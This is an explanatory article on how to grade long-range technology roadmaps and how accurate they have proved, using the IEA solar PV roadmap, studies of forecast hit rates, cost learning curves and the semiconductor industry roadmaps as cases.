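# How well long-range technology roadmaps have predicted outcomes

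## What a technology roadmap claims and how to check it

A technology roadmap is a published plan or projection that sets out the stages of a technological change with dates, quantities or both. Companies use roadmaps to decide which research to pay for, and governments use them to steer energy, space or industrial policy. A roadmap can cover five years or forty. A milestone is a dated stage that anyone can check, such as 200 gigawatts (GW) of solar power by 2020. Many roadmaps are now old enough to compare with what happened, but the result depends heavily on what kind of statement each milestone was.

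Roadmapping came out of American engineering. It is usually traced to the electronics company Motorola, whose managers used roadmaps in the mid-1970s to match technology spending to planned products, and whose staff published the first journal paper on the subject in 1987. *Technology roadmapping*, by Kerr and Phaal, traces it to a chart from more than a decade earlier, which its presenters at the US space agency NASA called "a coarse roadmap of space missions" in 1963. In the 1990s the semiconductor industry extended the practice from single firms to a whole sector. In 1997 a European association of research managers described two ways of drawing a roadmap. A group can fix a target and work backwards to find a route, or start from the technologies it has and work forwards to arrive at targets. Readers often cannot tell from the finished chart which method its makers used.

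### One roadmap, several kinds of claim

In 2010 the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris, published a roadmap for solar photovoltaic (PV) power. The summary foldout, the IEA's *Solar photovoltaic roadmap* (2010), contains these statements among others:

- World PV capacity "could reach 3 000 gigawatts" by 2050 and supply around 11% of electricity.
- The IEA expected system and generation costs to fall by more than 50% in the first decade.
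- PV on homes and businesses "will achieve" parity with retail electricity prices by 2020 in many regions.
- Governments and industry "must increase R&D efforts".
- Under the heading "Targets for utility sector", the price of a large system falls from $4,000 per kilowatt in 2008 to $1,800 in 2020.

The wording also differs between versions. The IEA's *Technology Roadmaps* (2010), in the abstract held by a US government library, says PV "will provide" around 11% of the world's electricity by 2050. The IEA's *Technology Roadmap* (2010), on the agency's own web page, says PV "could provide" 11% and adds that price parity by 2020 depends on "effective policies". An IEA announcement includes that condition but uses "will". Anyone grading the agency's forecast has to decide which version it meant.

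A forecast is a statement of what its author expects to happen, ideally with a probability. For example, a forecast that costs will halve, within a stated margin, is wrong if the actual costs fall outside that margin. If a forecast is given a 70% probability, a single miss is weak evidence against it. Showing that such probabilities are unreliable takes a batch of 70% forecasts in which far more or far fewer than 70% came true.

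A target is a result that someone intends or has orders to reach, whether or not it is likely. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, published by OTexts, defines goals as "what you would like to have happen" and says that businesses often confuse them with forecasts. If a minister orders 100 power stations but privately expects 70, and 70 are built, the target was missed but the forecast was exactly right. Exceeding a target doesn't prove foresight either, because the target may have been only a minimum.

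A scenario is a detailed account of one possible future, often without a probability. The IEA publishes its best-known scenarios each year in its World Energy Outlook, and *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) states that none of them is a forecast. Exploratory scenarios start from a set of policies and follow the consequences. For normative scenarios, modellers fix an outcome, such as net-zero emissions by 2050, and work out what would produce it. A scenario fails if it contradicts its own assumptions, not merely because events went another way. A set of scenarios fails if it is supposed to span the plausible futures but leaves out the one that happened.

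Readers tend to treat scenarios as forecasts, though. In *IEA*, an article about the 2026 Outlook for the news site Carbon Brief, Evans (2026) wrote that renewables "are set to become" the world's largest energy source in the early 2040s. If planners treat a central scenario as an expectation, it seems fair to score it as one, as long as the scorer says that it wasn't presented as one.

A conditional claim states what will happen if some condition holds, so it can be tested only when that condition is met. "With effective policies in place" is a poor condition because, if price parity had arrived late, a defender could have replied that the delay showed the policies were not effective. A usable condition is one that an observer can check without looking at the result, such as solar plants keeping priority access to the grid.

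### Six parts of a roadmap

Roadmaps also differ in what their claims are about. Six parts recur, though few documents contain them all.

1. **A cost or performance trend.** The IEA had the best ordinary silicon panels rising from 21% efficiency to 25% after 2020.
2. **A speed of adoption.** The solar milestones were 200 GW in 2020, 900 in 2030, 2,000 in 2040 and 3,000 in 2050, from 27 GW in 2010.
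3. **A date of invention**, when something that does not yet exist will first work. NASA's presenters thought a lunar base belonged in the later 1970s.
4. **An instruction to producers.** The IEA could only urge governments and firms to act. A state planning agency can give factories quotas.
5. **Background assumptions.** The solar cost figures rest on a 10% interest rate and on panels that last 25 years at first and 35 by 2030. The 2050 share rests on world electricity output of about 42,000 terawatt-hours, which is what the IEA's 4,572 terawatt-hours of solar at 10.8% implies.
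6. **An order of stages.** Solar would first be the cheapest option in selected uses, then match retail electricity prices, then wholesale prices.

The parts of a roadmap can fail separately. A roadmap may put every stage in the right order but get every date wrong, or predict the cost curve correctly but badly misjudge how fast buyers will respond. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a US advisory study, defines technology forecasting broadly enough to include invention, timing, performance and rate of diffusion, which is too much to cover with a single score.

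### The measures

The solar roadmap is a convenient example because it can be checked against published world totals for installed solar capacity. *14th Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (de l'Epine, 2026), a report for the IEA's photovoltaic research programme (IEA PVPS), gives totals of 231 GW at the end of 2015, 780 GW in 2020, 953 GW in 2021, 2,276 GW in 2024 and 2,974 GW in 2025. The total had passed 3,000 GW by April 2026.

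**Hit rate** is the share of checkable claims that came true, and it depends on what counts as a hit. If the four solar milestones are read as targets, meaning "at least this much by this date", the hit rate is 100%, but if they are read as forecasts with a margin of 20% either way, it is heading for zero. The 2020 figure was far too low, and solar capacity has already passed the upper margins for 2030 and 2040. It will almost certainly pass the 2050 margin too, as PV Tech reported that the trade body SolarPower Europe projects 6,600 GW by 2030 in its medium scenario.

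**The ratio of actual to projected quantity** shows the size of the miss, with 1 being an exact match. For 2020 it is 780 GW divided by 200 GW, or 3.9. The ratio depends on which edition of the roadmap is used. In the new version, *Technology Roadmap* (2014), the IEA wrote that capacity in 2020 would probably be twice what it had expected before, or about 400 GW, which gives a ratio of 1.95.

The ratio also depends on the outcome data. The first count for 2020, in IEA PVPS's *Snapshot 2021* (2021), was 760 GW, which would make the ratio 3.8. More recent totals are less certain. Of the 698 GW that de l'Epine counted as new in 2025, her slides label 90 GW an "expert guess". Kizhakedath (2026), in *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010*, reported a world total for 2025 of 2,393 GW from the International Renewable Energy Agency, nearly 600 GW below de l'Epine's total. Such gaps arise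 partly because some countries report the output of the panels themselves, while others report the smaller output that reaches the grid.

**Slippage** is how long after its planned date a milestone was reached. A reactor due in 2015 that starts up in 2022 has slipped seven years. Early arrival gives a negative number, and by de l'Epine's figures the solar milestones came 5, 9, 16 and 24 years early, though on the lower count the last had not been reached by the end of 2025. The gaps widen because the predicted growth rate was too low, and that kind of error compounds. Some scorers of AI scenarios use a related measure, the pace multiplier, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the scenario depicted.

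**Direction of bias** is whether the forecasts tend to miss in the same direction. Ratios of 2 and 0.5 are equally large misses in opposite directions, so together they show no bias, whereas two ratios of 2 do. The solar forecasts were all too cautious. Capacity grew more than the roadmap projected, and costs fell further. The IEA projected that the price of large systems would fall 80% between 2008 and 2050, while Kizhakedath reports a fall of 88% between 2010 and 2025. However, the four milestones lie on one growth curve, so missing them all is closer to one misjudgement than to four.

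The **Brier score** works only for forecasts that state probabilities. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0. Someone who gave 90% to a milestone that was reached and 70% to one that was not scores (0.01 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.25, the same as someone who answers 50% every time. A good score requires calibration, which means that the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Hardly any roadmap can be tested this way. Kerr and Phaal describe charts at the telecoms manufacturer Lucent Technologies that put probabilities on risks, and they call the practice rare even today.

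**Comparison with a simple rule** guards against crediting a roadmap for what the rule would also have got right. Take the IEA's revised expectation of about 400 GW for 2020. In 2013, the last full year before the revision, the world installed 38 GW and reached a total of 140 GW, according to de l'Epine's present figures. If the yearly market had stopped growing, seven more years at 38 GW would have brought the total to 406 GW. If the total had kept growing at 2013's rate of 37%, it would have reached about 1,285 GW. The actual total was 780 GW. So the IEA's revision did no better than assuming a flat market, and it missed by a somewhat larger factor than assuming unbroken exponential growth would have.

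The example also shows a weakness in the test. "The trend continues" can mean either rule, so a scorer who picks between them after seeing the outcome can make a roadmap look accurate or inaccurate. For claims that either come true or don't, the natural comparison is the base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the thing happened. If one milestone in five usually arrives on time, answering "20%" every time earns a Brier score of 0.16, and a forecaster has to score lower than that.

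### Four traps in scoring

Vague wording is the biggest problem, because it determines what can be scored. The phrase "in many regions" contains no number. NASA's presenters judged that crewed flights to Mars or Venus were "probably post-1980", which has not been refuted and would not be even if no one ever made the trip. Figures that look precise can also be ambiguous. The IEA's 11% milestone for 2050 was a share of electricity production, while IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (2026) puts solar at 10.5% of world electricity demand and 12% of consumption. Solar has therefore either passed the milestone or nearly reached it, depending on the denominator. Simple errors also make roadmaps harder to check. The IEA's web summary lists solar as providing 5% of electricity by 2050, but the foldout gives 2030 for the same share, so anyone grading from the summary alone would have the date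 wrong by twenty years.

Graders who know the outcome read such phrases differently from graders who don't. For example, "could reach" looks too cautious after a solar boom but would have looked exaggerated after a slump. The best protection is to write down what counts as a hit before looking up what happened. It also helps to have several people grade separately and to publish their disagreements instead of averaging their grades.

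The roadmaps that survive are a biased sample, because people remember the ones that were spectacularly right or laughably wrong and lose the rest. Suppose 100 roadmaps each contain one bold claim and ten of the claims come true. If later writers quote those ten and only five of the failures, the success rate looks like 67% when it was 10%. Even a company can lose track of its own roadmaps. Kerr and Phaal found capable ones from the early 1980s in the archives of the aerospace company Rockwell, yet Rockwell managers who visited Motorola in 1995 came away thinking the method was new to them. A complete list drawn up without regard to results is a much better sample, such as the 40 sector roadmaps that Canada's industry department co-sponsored between 1995 and 2011, or every edition of an annual outlook.

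The last trap can't be fully fixed, because a roadmap can change what it predicts. Bob Galvin, who ran Motorola, valued roadmaps partly because they "attract resources from business and government". The IEA wanted governments to adopt long-term solar targets so that manufacturers would feel safe building factories. In the semiconductor roadmap, firms assumed that Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would hold and asked what they had to develop to keep it true, so the plan helped make its own prediction come true. A warning can also prompt the action that makes it false.

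For this reason the National Research Council argues that accuracy is the wrong test, and that a forecast succeeds if the decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. That standard is reasonable for whoever commissions a roadmap, but it is difficult to apply afterwards because nobody can observe the decisions people would have made otherwise. It also makes a failed roadmap easy to defend, since anyone can claim that it improved decisions. A scorer can at least record who had control over the result. When a planning ministry or a chip industry meets its own milestone, the result is evidence of execution as much as of foresight, so scorers should not average it with forecasts by people who had no control over the outcome.

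## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been overall

Several researchers have checked old collections of long-range forecasts and found that about a third to about three quarters came true, depending on the study. Much of that range reflects what the researchers counted and how strictly, so the studies don't yield a single hit rate for technology forecasting. They do provide some evidence about which subjects and methods have produced more accurate forecasts.

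### Four attempts to grade forecasts in bulk

The most famous collection of such forecasts is a list of 100 technical innovations in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds to grade each innovation on a five-point scale: "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that had come true), "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" or "What?". An innovation passed if its average grade was "Okay" or better. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that about 45% of the innovations passed, including about 80% of those in computing and communication. The highest-rated innovations included the spread of computers through business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes, while the lowest-rated included human hibernation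 for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much better result, since they wrote that they would probably endorse 90 to 95% of the list. They rated a second list of 25 less likely innovations as even bets "give or take a factor of five", meaning probabilities between 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they put the first hundred above 83%. If they meant 90% for each and 45 came true, their Brier score is 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. However, they also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

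Two more studies came from one consultancy, first called the Tauri Group and later Bryce Space and Technology. The earlier one began with about 300 technology forecasts that the firm analysed for the US Defense Department. Fye and colleagues published the results in 2013. They found that forecasts based on quantitative data were the most accurate and that accuracy fell at horizons beyond ten years. They concluded that the long-term forecasts had done worse than random guesses.

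The later study, Mullins (2018), looked only at forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. The American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where Muehlhauser worked, funded it to learn how far to trust such forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* covered 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and established the outcomes of 435. The documents included *The Year 2000* again, two NASA outlooks and several United Nations projections, and fewer than a third of the forecasts were about technology. A forecast succeeded if the event came within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. For a ten-year forecast made in 1990, that means between 1997 and 2003. Of the 435 forecasts, 152 succeeded, or 35%.

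Kott and Perconti reported by far the highest accuracy. In 2018, two years before the target date, they assessed forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect. That average could mean that 76 in 100 forecasts were right, or that all 100 were about three-quarters right.

### Why the figures can't be averaged

The average of 45%, 35% and 76% is 52%, but it means very little. Two of the samples include *The Year 2000*. Albright's panel gave it 45%, and Mullins, who graded a different selection of its statements by a different rule, gave it 38% (12 out of 32).

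The scoring rule can determine whether an individual forecast counts as a success. In 1978 one of Mullins's documents predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close. But Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, and the share had reached 55% in 1985, so the forecast counts as a failure for being five years off. Muehlhauser gives this example in his notes for Open Philanthropy. He also found the opposite problem with forecasts that something would not happen, such as one that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. These forecasts have no arrival date, but many went into the results with a timing error of zero.

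The studies also lack a common baseline. Albright had none, so nobody can tell how many of the 100 innovations an ordinary engineer would have predicted in 1967. Mullins calculated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time, assuming that predicted dates are spread evenly over 36 years and that events fall within a span of 59 years. She tested only whether any forecasting method had done significantly worse than 21%. None had, but that doesn't support her conclusion that every method beat guessing. Forecasts based on expert opinion scored 17%, below the 21% expected from guessing. Her conclusion is reasonable for trend analysis, models and scenarios, which scored between 31% and 49% in the same test, if one accepts the 21% baseline, which Muehlhauser doesn't find convincing.

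Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study but advised against drawing major conclusions from it. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he argues that the rest of the evidence is just as thin. Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but did not define how accurate they had to be. Another predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of users or billions. Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. Mullins's team had to interpolate to grade a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000, because neither of its two sources had a figure for that year.

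Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. They had little reason to try hard, either. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, neither the forecasters nor the funders behind even the best-known exercises ever went back to check the forecasts. He found no study of varied forecasts at ten years or more that avoided all these problems. This is a serious objection to citing a hit rate as proof either that long-range forecasting works or that it doesn't.

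### The dispute over famous futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Sceptics replied that people have always been bad at predicting so far ahead. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky tried to test that claim on people who had thought about future technology but weren't famous for being right about it. He chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb Research, a consultancy, searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and sorted them into three categories: correct, incorrect, and ambiguous or near miss.

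Karnofsky looked at predictions made 30 or more years ahead and left out ambiguous cases and near misses. Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. On the predictions that Arb rated as difficult, Clarke got 58% right and Heinlein got 1 out of 17. Karnofsky called Asimov impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein bad, and concluded that the three together were mediocre but far from clueless.

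In 2022, a software engineer graded a different set of futurists, taken from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and gave much lower scores. He judged their predictions as written. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 4 out of 59 right, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. The engineer also went through Arb's spreadsheet and thought its grades were far too generous.

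The treatment of near misses explains only a little of the gap. Counting them and the ambiguous cases as failures lowers Asimov to 35%, Clarke to 40% and Heinlein to 28%. How graders interpret the predictions matters more. In 1964 Clarke predicted that people would be able to do business "from Tahiti or Bali just as well as" from London, perhaps within fifty years. Arb marked this correct. Karnofsky agrees, but only because he takes "business" to mean something like a business call. If it means a whole working life, "just as well" is a much stronger claim, and a strict grader could reasonably mark it wrong. Arb also marked as correct some statements that were barely predictions. For example, Asimov wrote that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well" be used to the full, which the engineer would have excluded because no outcome could contradict it.

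Graders have differed widely on the accuracy of Kurzweil's predictions. By his own count, 86% of 147 predictions were right or essentially right. Karnofsky reports that when volunteers rated the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019, ratings of false or weakly false outnumbered true or weakly true by almost three to one, so roughly a quarter were favourable. About 12% of the individual ratings were plain "true", but based on the same ratings, only 3 out of 105 predictions had an average close enough to round to "true".

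Grading forecasts as written is sometimes more lenient than Mullins's rule, though. In 1998 Dixon predicted that digital cameras would rival film by 2020. The engineer marked this correct but complained that it had happened long before. Under Mullins's rule the prediction would fail because the event came too early, since a 22-year forecast has a margin of less than seven years.

The two sides also graded different people, so the gap between 7% and 45% can't all come from their grading rules. Kurzweil attached dates to many bold claims, whereas most of the predictions in Arb's set had no clear date, so Arb had to supply one. Karnofsky himself calls Kurzweil too aggressive overall. The engineer noticed that people with deep knowledge of their own industry, such as Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, did much better than the professional futurists. That may well be true, but his sample is biased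 because he picked those people from memory for their good records.

### Expert judgement over 10 and 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has better evidence, though on world politics, because he asked for probabilities in advance and put the same questions to everyone. His 2005 book on expert judgement mostly covered forecasts of one to five years, and people often cite it as evidence that accuracy declines toward chance by year five. Muehlhauser looked up the figures and found a smaller decline than he had expected. The typical gap between experts' stated probabilities and actual frequencies was about 15 percentage points on short-term questions and 16 on longer ones. Their forecasts accounted for roughly 16% of the variation in outcomes on short-term questions and 13% on longer ones.

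As late as 2015, Tetlock wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious. But he had also collected some 25-year forecasts, the last of which came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) graded them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 and 1997, small groups of forecasters had estimated the probability that each country on a list would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered similar questions about borders and secession. The researchers deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change.

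Experts on nuclear proliferation were more accurate than the other forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Answering with the actual base rate every time would have scored about 0.078. Expertise made no difference on border questions, where the experts scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, though both groups beat the base-rate score of 0.128. As the forecast horizon lengthened, error grew about two and a half times as fast on border questions as on nuclear ones.

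Some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, which the strongest sceptics deny, but the evidence is slight. The study had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, of whom 15 in total counted as proliferation experts. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status, so the experts' advantage rests on three countries. Tetlock and colleagues list further weaknesses, including a rushed schedule and a probability scale with nothing between 0 and 10%, which led forecasters to answer zero 65% of the time. The questions also came from a short list of countries already under suspicion, and judging whether Pakistan will test a bomb is a different task from thinking of an invention that nobody has made yet.

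### Method, field and timing

Mullins found that forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 41% for qualitative trend analysis, 38% for models, 30% for scenarios and 16% for expert opinion. Fye and colleagues had also found quantitative methods best, which gives the ranking some support.

The comparison between forecasting methods in Mullins's sample is less solid than it looks, because the effect of the method is hard to separate from that of the document. Almost all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 survey by the think tank RAND, and all the qualitative trends came from one NASA report. The three documents that relied on numerical trends ranged from 20% to 68% in accuracy, a wider spread than the one between the methods. The RAND experts were also predicting when developments such as general immunisation against bacteria and viruses would occur,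 while one of the numerical documents was a UN projection of urban population. Numerical trends might have done no better than the experts on the RAND questions.

Fye and colleagues found that longer-range forecasts were less accurate, but Mullins found accuracy rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. Her scoring rule probably obscures some of the decline in accuracy, because it allows a ten-year forecast to be off by three years in either direction and a thirty-year forecast to be off by nine.

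Economic forecasts were the least accurate in Mullins's sample, at about 18%. Technology forecasts were at 37%, close to those for natural resources at 40% and population at 41%. Accuracy also varied widely within technology. Albright's panel judged about 80% of the computing and communication forecasts accurate but fewer than half of the whole list, so the other forecasts must have been far less accurate. Kott and Perconti likewise found that forecasts about gathering and processing information were more accurate than forecasts about physical effects. One likely reason is that computing costs fell along a fairly steady learning curve, which gave forecasters a trend to extend that they lacked for topics such as human hibernation.

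Mullins found that events were as likely to arrive early as late. The average miss was about five years for models and numerical trends and ten years for expert opinion. Events predicted by experts came about six years sooner than forecast on average, counting only those that happened. The calculation leaves out most of the evidence for the common belief that forecasters are too optimistic about technology, which this result seems to contradict. Mullins could calculate a timing error for only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis, because the rest had no known arrival date. A technology that was due in 1985 and still doesn't exist, for example, isn't counted in the average. Some of the early arrivals are also artefacts. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that NASA's deep-space stations would have in 1985, but the stations already had them in 1972, so the forecast was recorded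 as 13 years too pessimistic.

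## Forecasts of cost and performance

Forecasts of falling costs are easier to check than most futurists' predictions. A researcher can take an old price record, hide everything after a chosen year, forecast the hidden prices with a fixed rule and measure the error. This can be repeated thousands of times without arguing about what a prediction meant. The usual rules work fairly well for technologies that are already getting cheaper, but they are much less useful for predicting which technologies will start to.

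### Two rules for falling costs

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making something falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, meaning the total number ever made, doubles. Wright's law is the formula behind the learning curve:

C(x) = C₀ × (x / x₀)^(−b)

C₀ is the unit cost when cumulative production is x₀, C(x) is the unit cost when it reaches x, and b is a constant that forecasters estimate from past data. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−b). If costs fall 20% per doubling, 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. After four doublings, cumulative production is 16 times x₀ and the unit cost is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of C₀.

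Moore's law uses time instead of production. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, wrote in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he expected the rate to slow to once every two years. In the general form that researchers apply to other technologies, unit cost changes at a constant yearly rate μ, which is negative if the technology is improving:

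C(t) = C₀ × e^(μt)

Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast as long as production grows at a steady rate. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts costs by 20%, and that total doubles every two years, costs fall to 41% of their initial level in eight years, or by about 10.6% a year. If growth then slows so that each doubling takes four years, Wright's law predicts that after another eight years costs will be 64% of what they were when growth slowed, while Moore's law still predicts 41%.

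*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) points out that past data rarely show whether Wright's law or Moore's law is right, because improving technologies often grow exponentially for decades. In the tests reported in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), forecasts from the two laws usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. The choice still matters for policy, because under Wright's law building more solar panels makes the next ones cheaper, while under Moore's law the price would have fallen anyway. Way and colleagues prefer Wright's law because it fits the intuition that more effort brings more progress, but they accept that cumulative production doesn't directly cause costs to fall.

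### How fast the errors grow

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. Of these, 39 were chemicals and metals, and the rest included transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer. For each possible starting year, they took the average yearly change in cost over the previous five years and projected it forward for up to 20 years, producing 6,391 forecasts.

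Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year's value is last year's value plus the average trend plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent. After a bad year, the forecast restarts from the higher price instead of returning to the old trend line. Error therefore builds up in two ways as the forecast gets longer: the shocks accumulate, and any mistake in the estimated trend repeats every year. If τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes behind the estimate, the expected squared error grows in proportion to

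τ + τ²/m

With five past changes (m = 5), this gives 1.2 for one year ahead, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. The typical error grows with the square root of these figures, so it is five times as large at ten years as at one year, and about nine times as large at twenty. More data helps most at long range. With 16 past changes, the twenty-year figure drops to 45.

The actual squared errors grew in roughly this way but were about twice as large, because one year's change tends to resemble the previous year's. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this with one extra parameter, but they fitted it to the same errors it was meant to explain, which partly accounts for the close match afterwards. Their corrected formula, applied in 2013, gives a median forecast for solar panel prices ten years later of about 37% of the 2013 price, with roughly a two-in-three chance of a price between 18% and 76%.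 They also gave a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

The bigger problem is that Farmer and Lafond picked the 53 improving technologies by looking at each full record, including the years that the forecasts were supposed to predict. A forecaster at the time wouldn't have known which 13 to leave out. So the test supports only the claim that, if a technology improves over the long run, its past trend predicts its future cost with an error of known size. Even with this advantage, forecasts beyond about 11 years tended to be slightly too optimistic.

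### Experts, models and solar power

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested both laws against expert judgement. They checked forecasts for six energy technologies, made in various earlier years, against actual costs in 2019. The models' middle estimates were closer, and their ranges did better at capturing the actual costs. The experts still tended to give narrower ranges than the models for 2030. All the methods underestimated progress in almost all of the six technologies, whereas Farmer and Lafond found slight optimism. Results from only six technologies and one end date are weak evidence that trend models are too cautious in general.

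The experts may have been cautious partly because they feared ridicule. Gambhir, a researcher, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in ten years, even though there had already been one in solar power.

Integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy and climate to find low-cost ways to meet a climate target, did even worse. Way and colleagues gathered 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, it fell by about 80%, compared with 23% in the average projection.

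Many of these models do include Wright's law. If a model takes future prices into account, its solution is to build huge amounts of solar power to make it cheap, then more because it is cheap. To prevent this, modellers cap the speed of construction and set floor costs, below which the price can't fall. Actual costs have repeatedly fallen below these floors. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for floor costs, and they note that the constraints always make solar power look slower to deploy and more expensive.

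The modellers can fairly reply that they offered projections, not forecasts. The comparison is also uneven, because Way and colleagues tested Wright's law on past data using the amount of solar power actually built, which the modelling teams had to estimate. Still, a Wright's law forecast published in 2010 came far closer to the 2020 cost of solar power than any projection from these models or the IEA at the time. The models and the IEA did better on mature technologies such as fossil fuels.

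The pessimism seems to have continued after the decade ended. *Clean technology cost projections*, a 2025 dataset paper, cites recent studies in which many cost projections are still too high, especially for solar power and batteries. However, much of the case for trend models comes from a small, overlapping group of researchers. Farmer co-wrote both the 2015 test and the paper by Way and colleagues, and Way co-wrote the comparison with experts.

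### Technologies that did not get cheaper

Way and colleagues write that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Coal costs about what it did in 1890, because better mining methods have only made up for the loss of the easiest deposits. Carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use in oil recovery. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States rose by a factor of two or three, and for decades forecasts of it were too low by a factor of about three, according to Farmer and Lafond. Experts were too pessimistic about solar power and too optimistic about nuclear power, and in both cases past trends correctly indicated whether costs would rise or fall.

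Wright's law can describe nuclear power if b is zero or negative. The danger is in assuming a typical 20% learning rate for a technology that barely exists yet. Experts are often the only source of information about such technologies, as *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from the research centre CMCC, notes.

*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a newer method by Sievert and colleagues, in which experts have the easier task of rating how complex a design is and how much customising each unit needs. The researchers then convert the ratings into a likely range of learning rates. When they tried this on past data for wind, photovoltaic and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. That is encouraging, but all three technologies got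 cheaper, so a harder test would include nuclear power.

### The semiconductor roadmaps

The chip industry is the best-documented case of an industry forecasting its own performance. American chip makers drew up their first joint roadmaps in 1987 and 1988, after Japan had overtaken them in market share, while they were planning a research consortium called Sematech. *International Technology Roadmaps*, by Spencer and Seidel, describes the process from inside Sematech. In November 1992 about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Texas for three days, with Gordon Moore as chairman. Eleven working groups covered subjects such as packaging and lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light. They revised a draft until they agreed or ran out of sessions. The finished roadmap listed what each part of the manufacturing process had to achieve over the next 15 years.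 It also broke down the cost of a square centimetre of silicon, with 35% for lithography.

The 1994 National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS) assumed that chips would keep getting four times as complex every three years. Many experts doubted this but could not agree on a slower rate, so the roadmap kept the old one. In 1998 the Americans invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and the series became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). Kahng, who chaired the roadmap's design group, reports in *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002) that more than 800 people contributed to the 2001 edition. The tables marked every requirement with no known solution in red, and engineers called a solid block of these a "red brick wall".

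Forecasts of feature size, roughly the width of the smallest lines on a chip, were the most accurate. The table below compares the dates in the 1994 roadmap with the dates when microprocessors reached each size, as listed by Kyu in *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*.

| Feature size in micrometres | 1994 roadmap | Reached | Slippage in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1995 | 1995 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1998 | 1998 | 0 |
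| 0.18 | 2001 | 1999 | −2 |
| 0.13 | 2004 | 2001 | −3 |
| 0.10 | 2007 | 2004 (at 0.09) | −3 |
| 0.07 | 2010 | 2006 (at 0.065) | −4 |

The comparison is approximate because the roadmap's dates refer to memory chips, but no milestone was late. The organisers had planned for a new generation every three years, and the industry produced one about every two. Later editions also underestimated the pace. Semiconductor Digest reported that the industry reached 0.13 micrometres a year before the 2002 date in the 1999 edition. Kahng's slides for 2001 show the three-year cycle returning, with the note "so we have said before" acknowledging that earlier forecasts had shown the same.

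The area of a memory cell, which stores one bit, was harder to predict. In 2001 the ITRS groups planned for it to shrink to 0.0019 square micrometres by 2016, about one-seventieth of its size at the time. They then slowed the schedule twice, sped it up after a breakthrough and had to slow it again. By 2017 the successor roadmap listed that size for 2019, a three-year delay that is still a good result for a fifteen-year plan.

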